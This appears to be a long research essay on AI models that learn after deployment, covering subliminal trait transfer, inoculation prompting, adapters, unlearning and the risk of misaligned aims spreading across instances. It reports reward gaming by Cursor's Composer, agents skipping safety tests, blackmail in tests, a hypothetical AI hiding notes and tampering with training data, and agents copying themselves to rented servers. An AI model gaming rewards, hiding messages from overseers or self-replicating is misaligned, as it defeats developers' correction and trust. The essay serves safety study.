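The results vary widely. Three training runs of the main experiment gave 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%. Transfer from Llama to a Qwen student was weaker, at 25.5% compared with 16.2% for the untrained Qwen, and one of the three runs fell below the untrained model. A teacher that deleted things only after a trigger phrase did not pass on the habit, possibly because it had learned it too weakly. In a more realistic test of shell commands, the student used an unsafe setting first in only 2 of 26 tasks.

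### Imprinting through correct answers

*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) used correct, step-by-step answers to science and maths questions, which are more ordinary training data than number lists or one-line plans. Tang and Yen made two versions of the teacher model, Qwen3-32B, one more willing to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and one less willing. Both answered the same questions, and a question was kept only if every version of the teacher got it right.

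They then trained smaller models from three other model lines on the answers and tested them on ManagerBench, where an agent must choose between meeting its business objective and avoiding a stated risk of harm to people. A Qwen2.5-7B student of the harm-avoiding teacher chose the safe option in 58.7% of cases, compared with 31.0% for a student of the harm-accepting teacher. For Granite-4.1-8B, the figures were 51.5% and 28.1%. Both students also became better at the science questions.

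This difference survived each attempt to remove it:

- *Filtering.* The two teachers would have chosen different words at only about 2% of positions. Leaving these out of the loss cut the gap from 27.7 points to 19.6 for Qwen and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Leaving out the same number of random positions didn't reduce it.
- *Rewriting.* Another model paraphrased all the answers before training. In all nine combinations of rewriter and student, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher remained the more cautious one.
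- *Later safety training.* Tang and Yen trained the students on general safety preferences with DPO. This made them all more cautious, but students of the harm-accepting teacher stayed behind students of the unmodified Qwen3-32B.

| Student | Teacher | Safe choices before DPO | Safe choices after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Unmodified | 45.6% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harm-accepting | 31.0% | 39.3% |
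| Granite-4.1-8B | Unmodified | 44.7% | 72.5% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Harm-accepting | 28.1% | 65.5% |

Ordinary finetuning on safety data did far worse than DPO and lowered the rate of safe choices to between 3% and 8%.

Imprinting also occurred in on-policy training, where the teacher only scored answers the student had written, but the gap was smaller (7.4 points for Qwen and 9.1 for Granite). The effect was weaker when the teachers were versions of Mistral, and one of their students showed almost no difference. Imprinting did not affect every kind of safety behaviour, as the students showed no consistent difference on two standard tests of compliance with harmful requests. A developer who ran only those tests would have missed it.

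Tang and Yen deliberately gave their teachers opposite dispositions, and two ordinary teachers may differ much less. But the study shows that correct and harmless answers can also teach a student other traits, so being correct and harmless is not enough to make model-written text safe to train on.

### Leaving the text in during training

Inoculation prompting, the method described earlier for limiting what a model learns from flawed examples, also works against subliminal learning. Tan and colleagues put the owl prompt back into the student's context while it trained on the owl-loving teacher's numbers. When tested without the prompt, the student showed no general preference for owls.

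A comparison with context distillation explains why.

| | Context distillation | Inoculation prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Training answers | A model produces or scores them with the text in its context | Usually an existing dataset that shows an unwanted behaviour |
| Student's context during training | Request only | Request and a text that elicits the behaviour |
| What the weights have to learn | The text's effect on the answers | Whatever the text doesn't already account for |
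| Student's context in use | Request only | Request only |
| Intended result | The behaviour appears without the text | Less of the behaviour appears without the text |

In the staging example, a student without the note gets a gradient of $-0.6$, which moves the habit into its weights. If the student trains on the same answers with the note in its context, it already skips the tests as often as the teacher does, so the gradient is zero on average.

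Whether software removes an agent's notes from session logs before training could therefore matter a good deal. Removing them teaches the model to behave as if it had the notes, while leaving them in should keep more of the behaviour dependent on their presence. This is a prediction from the two methods, and none of these studies tested it on agent notes.

The gradient argument doesn't explain everything. A prompt telling the student that it *hates* owls worked as well, but one about loving birds did not. Tan and colleagues suspect the student mainly learns to give the word "owl" more weight, which would fit the results for crimson.

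Inoculation can also separate two traits that always occur together in the training data. Tan and colleagues trained a Qwen model on Spanish maths answers written in capital letters, with an instruction to respond in Spanish. When the model was asked other questions with a request to be concise instead of that instruction, it answered in English in capital letters 75% of the time. A model trained on the same answers without inoculation did so 2% of the time.

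Wichers and colleagues, in the other paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on four unwanted behaviours: cheating in code, relying on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, agreeing with users' wrong answers, and writing toxic replies. It reduced all four, mostly without much loss of the skill they wanted to teach. The effect also depended on the instruction's wording. In the test on agreeing with wrong answers, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the instruction much less effective.

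Inoculation is limited for hidden traits mainly because a developer has to know which trait to inoculate against. Someone who sees only numbers has no reason to mention owls. SALVE might identify the trait, at least if it is simple.

Work in 2026 has mostly examined the limit already described, that the behaviour can return when a later prompt resembles the training instruction. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that the behaviour returned less when the training answers came from the model itself or included reasoning, but neither change eliminated it. They note that Anthropic has used inoculation in training its production models, probably under conditions closer to these. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt brings back more of the behaviour when it produces internal activity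 in the model more similar to that produced by the training instruction.

Attempts to fix the problem have had mixed success. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moved the instruction to an earlier stage of training and used an invented token, but every later prompt that contained the token increased misbehaviour, and prompts that negated it often did too. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that inoculation prompts often failed to elicit the unwanted behaviour before training, possibly because the models refused harmful requests. Prompts that elicit a behaviour weakly also tend to inoculate against it weakly, and the paper proposes adapters as an alternative. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a further round of training that teaches the model to give its normal answers even when the inoculation prompt is in its context. This is nearly the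 reverse of context distillation, since the training target comes from the model without the prompt.

### Approving notes by reading them

An engineer who must approve every note before an agent trains on it can still catch bad advice that is written down. If the only unwanted influence on the teacher is a note in its context, an engineer who reads the whole context will also see the cause of any hidden effect, but one who reads only the training examples may miss it.

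The harder case is a teacher whose habit is already in its weights. Say the company trained an agent on the staging note last month, noticed the mistake, deleted the note and went back to the original weights. It then uses last month's model, which still skips the tests, to write training examples from a new set of notes about code formatting. The engineer reads the notes and examples and finds nothing wrong, because none of them concern tests. The student could still pick up some of the habit. This is most likely when the student and teacher share the same starting weights, as they do here. Text that a model writes for itself during a sleep phase carries the same risk.

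No one has run this experiment with real notes. The deletion study is the closest, and it suggests that a small amount of text can be enough, since its students trained on 64 to 245 short plans. An engineer who rejects every example that mentions skipping tests could also make things worse, if the pattern of the remaining examples carries its own signal.

So approval has to cover both the notes and the model that wrote or scored the examples, and someone has to test how the trained model behaves. If a habit does get through, explicit instructions may still suppress it. In the deletion study, when the task explicitly forbade destruction, the students made destructive choices in 0% to 3% of trials in almost every condition.

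## Inspecting, limiting and reversing an update

Suppose the company discovers that its agents have been skipping the staging tests for a month. An engineer opens the notes, deletes "the staging tests are unreliable, skip them" and starts a new session. The agent still skips the tests, because training has already built the habit into its weights. Whether the engineer can undo it depends mostly on what the company saved and how it organised the training.

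### Records and screening before training

The easiest precaution is to keep a log that links each change in the weights to its source, like the one suggested for Google's sleep system. When the source is a set of notes, the log should also record which model wrote the training examples and which adapter or *checkpoint* (a saved copy of the weights) the training produced. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) suggests making such logs mandatory for models that learn after release.

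Engineers can also use the record to decide what to test. For the staging note, they need at least two test cases, one where the server is overloaded and one where it is working. If the model skips the tests in both cases, it has learned to skip them but not that it should do so only when the server is overloaded.

Screening the examples for harmful content is useful but not sufficient. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cites an earlier finding that ten adversarial examples can compromise a model's safety. An attacker could also feed bad examples to a learning agent one at a time. The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that these would be much harder to detect than a whole dataset submitted at once.

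Filtering out bad training examples can teach a model to produce more of them. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on users' reactions to its work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they originally discarded examples with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then received no penalty for failing. They fixed this by keeping the invalid calls as negative examples.

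### Limiting how far the model moves

Training can include a penalty for departing from an earlier version of the model. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey, gives a general loss whose two main terms are

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\lambda R(p_\theta,p_{\text{old}})$$

Here $L_{\text{new}}$ measures how badly the model fits the new preferences, $R$ measures how far it has moved from versions that developers already approved, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Thomson* (2026) trained a model towards a written constitution, tried two strengths of a KL penalty along with other settings, and chose the combination that aligned the model best without reducing its general ability.

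The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes a similar limit for models in use, with automatic re-evaluation if a model drifts too far from the version that evaluators tested. But a narrow habit barely changes the average distance. Suppose one decision in a thousand concerns the staging tests, and training changes only the probability of skipping them, from 0.3 to 0.9. The KL divergence is 0.79 nats at that decision but only 0.0008 on average. A harmless change of style that moved every two-way choice from 0.5 to 0.6 would average 0.02, about 25 times as much. A limit that allows the new style would therefore also allow the habit.

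*In-Cell Learning* (2026) sets a stricter kind of limit for models whose released weights are rounded to 4 bits, by allowing only changes that leave the released file the same. The paper proves that training can't exceed this limit. Its premise is that benchmark reports, safety reviews and outside approvals all refer to one exact set of released weights, so changing those weights makes those documents obsolete. The running model still learns, so its behaviour can change while the file stays the same.

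### A separate adapter for each body of notes

Another option is to let training change the model's behaviour as much as needed, but keep each change in its own adapter. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Distillation as Latent Memory Management*, distilled several hundred documents this way. They froze the original weights and trained a new adapter for each document on 1,000 model-written questions.

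With hundreds of adapters, the system has to choose which one to use for a new question:

1. Search software finds the three or five documents closest to the question and takes their adapters as candidates.
2. A small router switches on each candidate for one token and picks the most suitable, based partly on how certain the model is about that token.
3. If the model is too uncertain even with the chosen adapter, the system switches it off and answers with the original model.

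The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on questions about stories (NarrativeQA) and Wikipedia passages (SQuAD). Both scores are out of 100 and measure overlap with reference answers. The versions with search used three candidates.

| | Stories | Wikipedia passages |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no document | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| One adapter, trained on each document in turn | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Separate adapters, chosen by the system | 27.7 | 46.6 |
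| Separate adapters, correct one supplied | 36.8 | 57.0 |
| Documents found by search and put in context | 46.6 | 72.2 |
| Correct document in context | 55.0 | 85.4 |

The single adapter forgot quickly. In a smaller model, its score on the stories fell from 26.5 right after it learned the relevant document to 6.6 after it learned one more. It is a weak baseline, though, because it ended up scoring below the untrained model, which suggests that the training damaged the model in general. Dennis and colleagues retrained one adapter on all their facts in every cycle and saw no such collapse.

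For the larger model, searching the text was also much more accurate than using adapters. The argument for adapters here is that, with 4,000-token documents and three candidates, they needed about 415 times less computation per question than putting the documents in the context.

The third step matters because an irrelevant adapter can lower accuracy. On common-sense questions unrelated to the documents, the original model scored 85.2%. Always switching on the closest adapter reduced this to 72.4%, and checking the model's certainty first raised it to 79.4%. However, the model can be certain and wrong. If an adapter had thoroughly learned to skip the staging tests, the model would be very certain about skipping them, and the adapter would pass the check.

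In Zheng and colleagues' design, each layer computes with $W_0+\Delta W$, where $W_0$ is the frozen original and $\Delta W$ comes from the adapter, so removing the adapter restores exactly $W_0$. If the staging note has its own adapter, the engineer can delete it to remove the habit and keep every other lesson. Zheng and colleagues didn't study deletion as a safety measure.

Removing the adapter reverses the update only if nobody has merged it into the main weights or trained another model on answers it influenced. A student model trained on those answers keeps the behavior it learned from them, and an engineer needs the record from before training to find such models.

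Separate adapters also take up a lot of space. At the size Zheng and colleagues used, an adapter for the 7-billion-parameter model holds about 160 million numbers, or about 320 megabytes. The Wikipedia passages averaged 159 tokens, less than a kilobyte of text. A company would probably use smaller adapters and group its notes, perhaps by project or by week, but removing one bad lesson would then also remove the rest of its group.

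### Removing one lesson from a joint update

If the company trained on the whole month's notes together, it has no separate part to remove. A toy model with two weights shows the problem. It gives a score for skipping a check:

$$s=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$$

Here $x_1$ is 1 for any slow check, $x_2$ is 1 only for the staging tests, and both weights start at 0. One note says to skip the staging tests. Another, which is good advice, says to skip a slow spelling check when nobody has changed the documentation. Training on both notes until each score is 1 gives $w_1=1$ and $w_2=0$.

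The engineer might try to remove the bad lesson by subtracting what training on the staging note alone would have given, 0.5 and 0.5, from the joint result. This leaves 0.5 and −0.5. The score for skipping the staging tests is now 0, but the score for skipping the spelling check has dropped to 0.5, so half of the good lesson is gone.

Returning to the original weights and training on the good note alone doesn't work either. It gives 1 and 0 again, and the model skips the staging tests because they are slow. The engineer has to add an example in which the agent runs those tests, which gives 1 and −1.

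Real models have billions of weights and can keep lessons more separate than this. Going back to an earlier checkpoint and retraining without the note is still the most dependable repair, since it removes the note's influence. The essay *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* describes the ability to roll back updates as one of the most important properties of a safe learning agent. But the company has to pay for the retraining, and it should test the result in case the remaining notes produce the same habit.

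*Unlearning* aims to avoid this expense by removing a chosen piece of knowledge or behaviour from the current weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares it to brain surgery and says that nobody knows how to do it reliably. Unlearning may only hide the knowledge or behaviour, so that the model passes its tests but later training brings it back.

Tests of a model's answers may not reveal the difference. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026), researchers deliberately built models that did well on safety tests but were fragile. When they finetuned one of these, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, on harmless instructions, its safety scores fell substantially, even when those instructions had not been used to build it. A model can therefore pass safety tests and then fail them after a single update on harmless data, but the experiment does not show how often unlearning produces such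 models.

The charter experiment by Baines and colleagues is a less artificial warning. Retraining changed the model's choices, but the model still endorsed the charter in conversation. Training against the staging habit could similarly make the agent run the tests without removing the lesson that they are unreliable. An engineer could check for this by giving a copy of the repaired model some harmless extra training and seeing whether it starts skipping tests again. If it does, the lesson was only hidden, but the lesson may remain even if the model keeps running the tests. None of these studies tried unlearning on lessons from an agent's notes.

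### Comparing a model with its earlier checkpoint

All of these repairs require someone to notice the habit first. An engineer who doesn't know what to look for can compare the model's internal activity before and after training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that this comparison can reveal what a model trained on, even when the text it is reading is unrelated to the training.

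They ran both versions of a model on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and computed

$$\delta_j=h_j^{\text{after}}-h_j^{\text{before}}$$

where $h_j$ is the activity in a middle layer at token $j$. They averaged this over all the texts for each of the first five tokens, then read the result in two ways. One translates $\delta_j$ into the words it makes more likely. The other uses a scaled-up $\delta_j$ as a steering vector while the finetuned model answers everyday requests, which exaggerates whatever the training added.

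The first method produced "cat", "kitty" and "tiger" for a Qwen model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. With the second, a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist produced an answer about "cozy cat coffee".

Minder and colleagues tested whether an AI investigator based on GPT-5 could work out what 33 finetuned models had learned. The models ranged from 1 to 32 billion parameters, and most had been trained on false facts or harmful advice.

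| | Identified the broad subject | Identified most of the details |
|---|---|---|
| Activity differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Activity differences, up to 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No activity differences, up to 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

Identifying the subject of an update is much easier than identifying what it taught the model. For one model trained on false baking advice, the investigator reported technical culinary instruction and recipe language. That report would point an engineer to baking, but not to the wrong oven temperature the model had learned.

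The traces seem to come from a theme that all the training examples share. Because the theme never varies, a model can lower its loss by always representing it, even where it is irrelevant. Removing this constant component made the models worse at predicting their training documents, and made two of the three better at predicting ordinary text.

Varied training data therefore weakens the traces, and broad chat training left almost none to read. Adding one ordinary web page for every ten training documents made the traces much fainter, and with equal numbers the investigator's average grade fell below the level for naming the subject. Slocum and colleagues used equal numbers in their main experiments on false beliefs, so a developer who followed their recipe could implant a claim firmly and leave little for this method to find. The mixing experiments used small models, though, so larger ones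 may differ. Using fewer training documents also made the traces fainter, but the models then believed the false facts less.

A month of notes from one software company would fall between these cases. The comparison might well show that a model has trained on this company's projects, which the engineer already knows. It is much less likely to identify one lesson about staging tests among hundreds.

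*Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) aims for a complementary approach, which is to declare in advance what an update may change and then check that nothing else changed. For the staging tests, this would mean listing the agent's usual safety checks as behaviour that must stay the same.

### Why a single test before release tells less

Safety testing normally relies on the weights staying fixed after release, so that people use the same model that evaluators tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates what happens otherwise with an imaginary assistant called CodeBot, which learns from its users. When CodeBot refuses some security requests, some users reply that they are professionals who need the answer for legitimate work. Most of them are telling the truth. If CodeBot learns from what satisfies users, it gradually refuses less often, although nobody has attacked it. Six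 months later, the original test results no longer describe the model in use.

The obvious way to catch a bad update is to test every new version, as Cursor does with Composer. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from user sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates all the weights, and tests for significant regressions. In a comparison on live users, the updated model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

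Such checks can miss slow changes if they compare each version only with the previous one. Suppose every update makes an agent 0.3 percentage points more likely to skip the staging tests, starting from 30%. At one update every five hours, it makes 144 updates in 30 days and ends at about 73%. A test with 1,000 simulated deployments has a margin of error of several points when it compares two versions, so each step looks like noise. Comparing every version with the original would reveal the trend within days. (These rates are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any gradual drift.)

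Jackson and colleagues found a similar decline in Composer by monitoring it over time. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. When the researchers noticed that the rate of edits was falling, they changed the reward.

Frequent testing can also teach the model to pass the tests if the test sessions enter the training data. Recording where each example came from allows software to exclude those sessions. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that the behaviour of an agent with stored memories may depend on months of connected experience, which evaluators can't easily reproduce before release. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* discusses testing how a system changes as it learns instead of testing one frozen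 version, but warns that such tests face serious complications.

### Character training at every update

Safety training has usually come near the end of a model's development, so no later training could undo it. A model that keeps learning loses this protection. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* therefore suggests that companies could add a small amount of character training before each release in a daily cycle like Cursor's.

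This is only a proposal. Composer's cycle rewards good coding work, and Jackson and colleagues did not test character training. Their results show that a company can retrain, check and release a model several times a day, but they do not show that regular character training would keep the model's values stable.

Some indirect evidence supports putting safety training last in each cycle. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model lost more of its safety when task training came after safety training than when it came before. One possible reason it cites is that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, where later training can easily change the model's choices. The study itself examines replay, which mixes old training examples into later training. Replaying safety examples in each day's data would be an alternative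 to a separate safety stage.

If each day's model, with the constitution in its context, teaches the next day's model, any drift in how it interprets the constitution can carry over. An earlier, frozen model would be a safer teacher, as it was for Ye and colleagues in Sokoban.

Character training probably wouldn't fix the staging habit, because a constitution doesn't cover one company's server. It might make the agent more careful in general, but a more direct fix is to retrain the agent on the situation in which it misbehaves. The same essay suggests that developers could do this quickly when they see the misbehaviour, instead of adding another line to the agent's prompt. For the staging tests, they would train on examples in which the server works and the agent runs the tests, like the extra example that the toy model needed. The essay cautions that a method that teaches an agent new skills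 well may not correct its behaviour equally well.

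## Could one instance's notes become every later instance's goals?

Skipping the staging tests is a bad habit, but a limited one. A more serious possibility is that training on notes could spread an aim. One instance decides that something matters, the decision gets into the training data, and later instances want the same thing. Several writers have argued for parts of this since 2025. Put together, the argument has five steps:

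1. An instance forms or adopts a lasting aim, meaning one that reaches beyond its current task.
2. It writes the aim down, or acts on it, in a way that enters the data for the next round of training.
3. Consolidation trains the aim into the weights.
4. Later instances have the aim without ever having considered it.
5. Those instances produce more notes and sessions that reflect the aim, and the next round trains on them.

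If any of the first three steps fails, the aim never reaches later instances. If only the fifth fails, the aim reaches them but doesn't become more common.

### Habits, beliefs and goals

A *habit* is a tendency to take a certain action in a certain kind of situation. A *belief* is something a model treats as true when deciding what to do. A *goal* is an outcome a model tries to bring about, using different means in different circumstances. Any of these could lead an agent to skip the staging tests.

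| | Staging example | What the agent does once it learns that the server works | Closest evidence that training can pass it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | It deploys without running the tests | It may still skip them | Students of a teacher that deleted things chose deletion more often |
| Belief | It takes the tests to be unreliable | It runs them | Models trained on false claims used them in related tasks |
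| Goal | It wants its changes live as soon as possible | It skips them and looks for ways around other slow checks | Documents about a constitution changed how models acted in tests of blackmail |

The experiments clearly show that training passes on habits and beliefs. The evidence for goals is weaker. Training on Anthropic's constitutional documents changed models' behaviour in situations the documents didn't describe, which suggests the models learned something broader than a habit. But a developer wrote the constitution, and the training used far more text than an agent's notes would contain.

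Tang and Yen's students also came close, because they picked up a teacher's willingness to accept harm to people. However, they only had to choose between a business objective and safety, so the test didn't show whether a student would find its own ways to pursue an outcome. The students that named owls as their favourite animal are even weaker evidence, since nobody tested whether they would act to benefit owls.

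To tell a goal from a habit, researchers would have to block the usual action and see whether the model finds another way to get the same result. No one has done this with a model trained on an agent's own notes.

### Step 1: An instance forms a lasting aim

Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that new beliefs can change an agent's behaviour even if it doesn't invent a new goal. A child who learns that meat comes from killing animals may become a vegetarian. Similarly, an agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people might conclude that "people" includes some animals or AIs, and save that conclusion. It would then apply those values very differently. Herd accepts that most learning only helps an agent pursue the aims it already has.

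Samuel Knoche argues in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* that safety training teaches rules in terms of the model's current concepts. If later learning changes what the model counts as deception or harm, the same rule can produce different behaviour. For example, the model may stop refusing a request because it no longer classifies it as harmful.

This makes the first step easier to defend, because it needs only a change of belief, and experiments have shown that training can implant beliefs. But they haven't shown that an implanted belief changes whom or what a model's values cover. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* proposes testing this by training a model on documents about a newly discovered animal and checking whether the model gives that animal's welfare the same weight as other animals'.

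That essay belongs to a 2026 series by the research group Aether, introduced in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*. The series describes three ways an agent's values could change after release. Two concern how a goal arises, and the third concerns how a goal spreads between instances.

The first route is training on everyday work. A developer can choose training tasks that encourage good behaviour, but an agent that learns on the job learns from whatever work it gets. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares this to people who become less honest about how they spend their time when their pay depends on billable hours. It also describes an experiment that trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing.

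The second route is *value systematization*, the researcher Richard Ngo's term for coming to see one's existing values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. Utilitarians do this when they start from ordinary moral intuitions and end up caring mainly about total welfare. The process can lead to more concern for animals, or in an extreme case to the conclusion that killing everyone would be good because it would end suffering. An agent might start systematizing its values when being helpful conflicts with being harmless and it has to decide which matters more. Developers may also encourage it. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to reflect on its values until it endorses them.

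*Angles of attack for continual learning safety* takes two objections seriously. The first is that agents may reflect on their strategies but never on their highest goals. The second is that even if they do reflect on those goals, their original training may have given them good enough motives that little changes. The series replies to the first objection that planning often involves asking whether a subgoal is worth pursuing, so any capable agent will have the habit of questioning goals. That seems right for subgoals, but it leaves open whether agents would also question their deepest values.

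There is little direct evidence for this step. Herd mentions chatbots that called themselves "Nova" and said they wanted to survive, and groups of models that talked to each other at length and "plotted a revolution". He calls these signals noisy and had not tried to reproduce them. Some models act against people's wishes in tests like the blackmail scenario, but within one session and in a situation that researchers built to tempt them. In an early 2026 comment on Knoche's essay, Herd wrote that he had become somewhat more optimistic, though still not very optimistic, about aligning models that keep learning.

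### Step 2: The aim enters the training data

Alex Mallen argues in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025) that aims concerned with long-term influence are particularly likely to spread, because an instance with such an aim has a reason to make later instances share it. Many of these aims are dangerous. Most other aims give an agent no reason to pass them on. For example, an instance that wants to finish today's task has no reason to care what next week's instances want.

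Mallen's example is an AI that sometimes dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. Usually it does something small about this within a task. Occasionally it leaves a prominent note, in a memory store that people can't read, to make later instances care more about the issue. Over time the concern could grow strong enough that the AI secretly tampers with the training data of future models. (Mallen adds that the AI's motives in this story might be justifiable.)

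Mallen calls the risk speculative, because nobody had seen a clear case or knew what kind of memory such aims would spread through. In the nearest documented cases, chatbot personas spread with human help. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites reports of personas that persuaded users to share "seed prompts", which bring up the same persona in other people's chats.

How easily an instance can influence later ones also depends on the type of training. When a company uses RL with human ratings, people decide which behaviour to reinforce, so an instance has no intended way to send a message to its successors. Mallen notes that it would have to game the ratings, perhaps in coordination with other instances, and even then it might not get a specific idea across. Supervised training meant to help a model remember its past work is a much better channel for such a message,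 and the methods for training on an agent's notes are of this kind.

An instance's aim might influence its successors even if it never appears in a note. In Dang and colleagues' experiment, student models trained on plans that contained no deletions still learned to delete things. An aim could pass through ordinary work in the same way, though the experiment showed this only for a habit.

Another objection is that selection among notes may be weaker and more benign than RL. RL works through a huge number of attempts, while notes go through far fewer rounds, and a note only has an effect if a model with fixed weights follows it. Notes that help with this week's work also tend to displace notes that would help only in six months. On this view, the first faults to spread will be those developers already know from training, such as careless work and cheating. Cursor's experience with Composer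 fits this, since the model's needless clarifying questions protected its score and had nothing to do with long-term influence.

I find this objection fairly convincing for notes that stay in a file. It is less convincing once a company trains on the notes, because the weights then change, and each round of training could make the next model more willing to act on similar notes. A difference between training and use also favours Mallen's side. In a typical training exercise, the work disappears when the exercise ends. An agent that spends months on a real project has a more obvious reason to care what later instances will do, because they will continue its work.

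### Step 3: Consolidation trains the aim in

The training method determines whether a written aim would become a disposition. With context distillation, a note such as "gain more influence over deployments" becomes a disposition only if the teacher acts on it, or if software keeps just the sessions in which the teacher did.

Sutradhar and Roger's small blackmail experiment suggests that models often wouldn't act on a goal they read in a prompt. Direct training on text doesn't depend on whether a teacher model would act on the goal, but Slocum and colleagues typically needed thousands of documents to implant a claim. A single note among hundreds would have much less effect, unless a pipeline expands it into many training examples. No study has measured this for a note that states a goal.

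A company can also avoid this step by leaving lessons in text. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that notes will be enough for most work. It adds that separate weights for each customer are a nuisance because the company has to retrain them whenever a new model comes out and can no longer process many customers' requests together as efficiently.

The Aether series considers it somewhat unlikely that AI companies will give the public agents whose weights can change without limit in ways nobody can read, especially if notes work well enough. Early choices could reinforce this, because once developers have built tools around readable notes and use them to find bugs, a method based on weights would have to be much better to justify switching.

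So far companies have mostly behaved this way. Anthropic's memory for Claude still consists of text, though a few companies, such as Engram, train on their customers' work. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

#### Whether notes can be enough

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks notes have a basic limit. In a discussion of his essay *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he imagines a model trained on text with all linear algebra removed, then given several linear algebra textbooks in its context. He asks whether it could solve hard problems that the books don't cover.

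Byrnes predicts that it could not. A reader must understand matrices before matrix multiplication, and matrix multiplication before eigenvectors. A transformer processes each token through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what lower layers have computed, so it has a limited number of steps for building one new concept on another. The limit is the same at the next token because the weights haven't changed. A human student has weeks to study, and her brain changes as she learns.

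A reply in the same discussion is that the model can write as it works. It might work out that a matrix is a way of transforming space, write a clear explanation, and then read that explanation with its early layers. RL could teach it to write explanations it can easily absorb. The reply also includes the practical point that even automating AI research may not require whole new fields of concepts. Byrnes answers that an explanation the model writes for itself is just one more page of textbook. Nobody had run the experiment when he wrote.

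The Aether series takes the middle position that notes may be enough for most jobs, while the hardest research may need weights that keep changing. It therefore treats it as plausible that companies will use agents with changing weights mainly internally and with a few trusted partners, and release tested snapshots to everyone else. In that case, an aim could spread among a company's internal agents before reaching the public in a snapshot.

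#### Notes are easier to copy

Keeping lessons in text creates a different risk, which is that an agent could easily copy itself. *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026) discusses agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework. About 50 kilobytes of text files define what makes one of these agents distinctive, and any capable model can run the agent. A model with 500 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte, roughly 20 million times as much. An agent with access to its owner's cloud account could rent a server, install the framework, copy its files across and start a second version of itself in minutes.

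An aim in a text file could spread to new machines without anyone training on it or stealing any weights. The essay predicts that this will happen sooner than the theft of weights but do less harm, and compares the spread to that of computer viruses. Model providers could refuse to run such agents, but this wouldn't stop an agent that uses an open model.

The Aether series accepts that text is more dangerous than weights in this respect. It still treats opaque updates with no limit on their size as the greater concern, because developers may be unable to find a worrying aim in them, watch it move between instances or delete it.

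### Step 4: Later instances have the aim without considering it

The experiments on false claims support this part of the argument, since models rarely dislodged a trained claim just by thinking about it.

A goal may be even harder to correct than a belief. An agent can learn from a status page that the staging tests work, but not that speed is the wrong thing to want. To correct that goal, an instance would have to notice a conflict between it and its other values.

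Strong character training could help here. Later instances would also have the character that their developer trained into them, and they might reject behaviour that doesn't fit it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* expresses cautious optimism that better character training will make a model's values hard to override, even with a lot of finetuning.

The evidence is mixed, because trained traits held up well against hostile prompts but poorly against further training that directly opposed them. An aim that arises by accident would probably oppose the model's character less directly than that training did, so it might do less damage but also be harder to notice.

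Character training might also work less well on a model that has changed a lot. It relies partly on patterns in human writing, where someone who promises to be honest usually goes on to be honest. If later training weakened that connection, a model could learn to repeat the promise without being honest.

More broadly, Knoche cautions that much safety work assumes frozen weights. Chan likewise warns, in the 2026 conference talk *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, that many techniques assume a single, unchanging base model. A character that passed every test at release might not hold after a year of updates.

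### Step 5: The aim produces more of its own training data

A simple model shows what the last step requires. Suppose a share $f$ of instances have the aim, and each of them contributes $k$ times as much to the training data as an ordinary instance does. If the next model shows the aim as often as its training data does, the new share is

$$f'=\frac{kf}{kf+(1-f)}$$

Each round therefore multiplies the odds, $f/(1-f)$, by $k$. If $k=1$, the aim stays as common as it was. If $k=2$ and one instance in 1,000 has the aim at the start, about half of them have it after ten rounds. If $k=0.5$, with the same start, about one in a million have it after ten rounds.

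Training on its own outputs therefore makes a model's aims more extreme only if something gives those aims a disproportionately large share of the data. Mallen's argument is a reason to expect $k$ to be above 1 for aims concerned with influence, since instances with those aims would write more notes about them. The objection about selection is that a filter keeping only useful notes would tend to discard these, which is a reason to expect $k$ to be below 1. Nobody has measured $k$ for any aim.

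The model leaves out some things that could matter. Software that loads a shared note into every session could spread an aim to all instances within a day, without any training. Training can also generalise, so that a language model shows a trait in more situations than its training examples covered.

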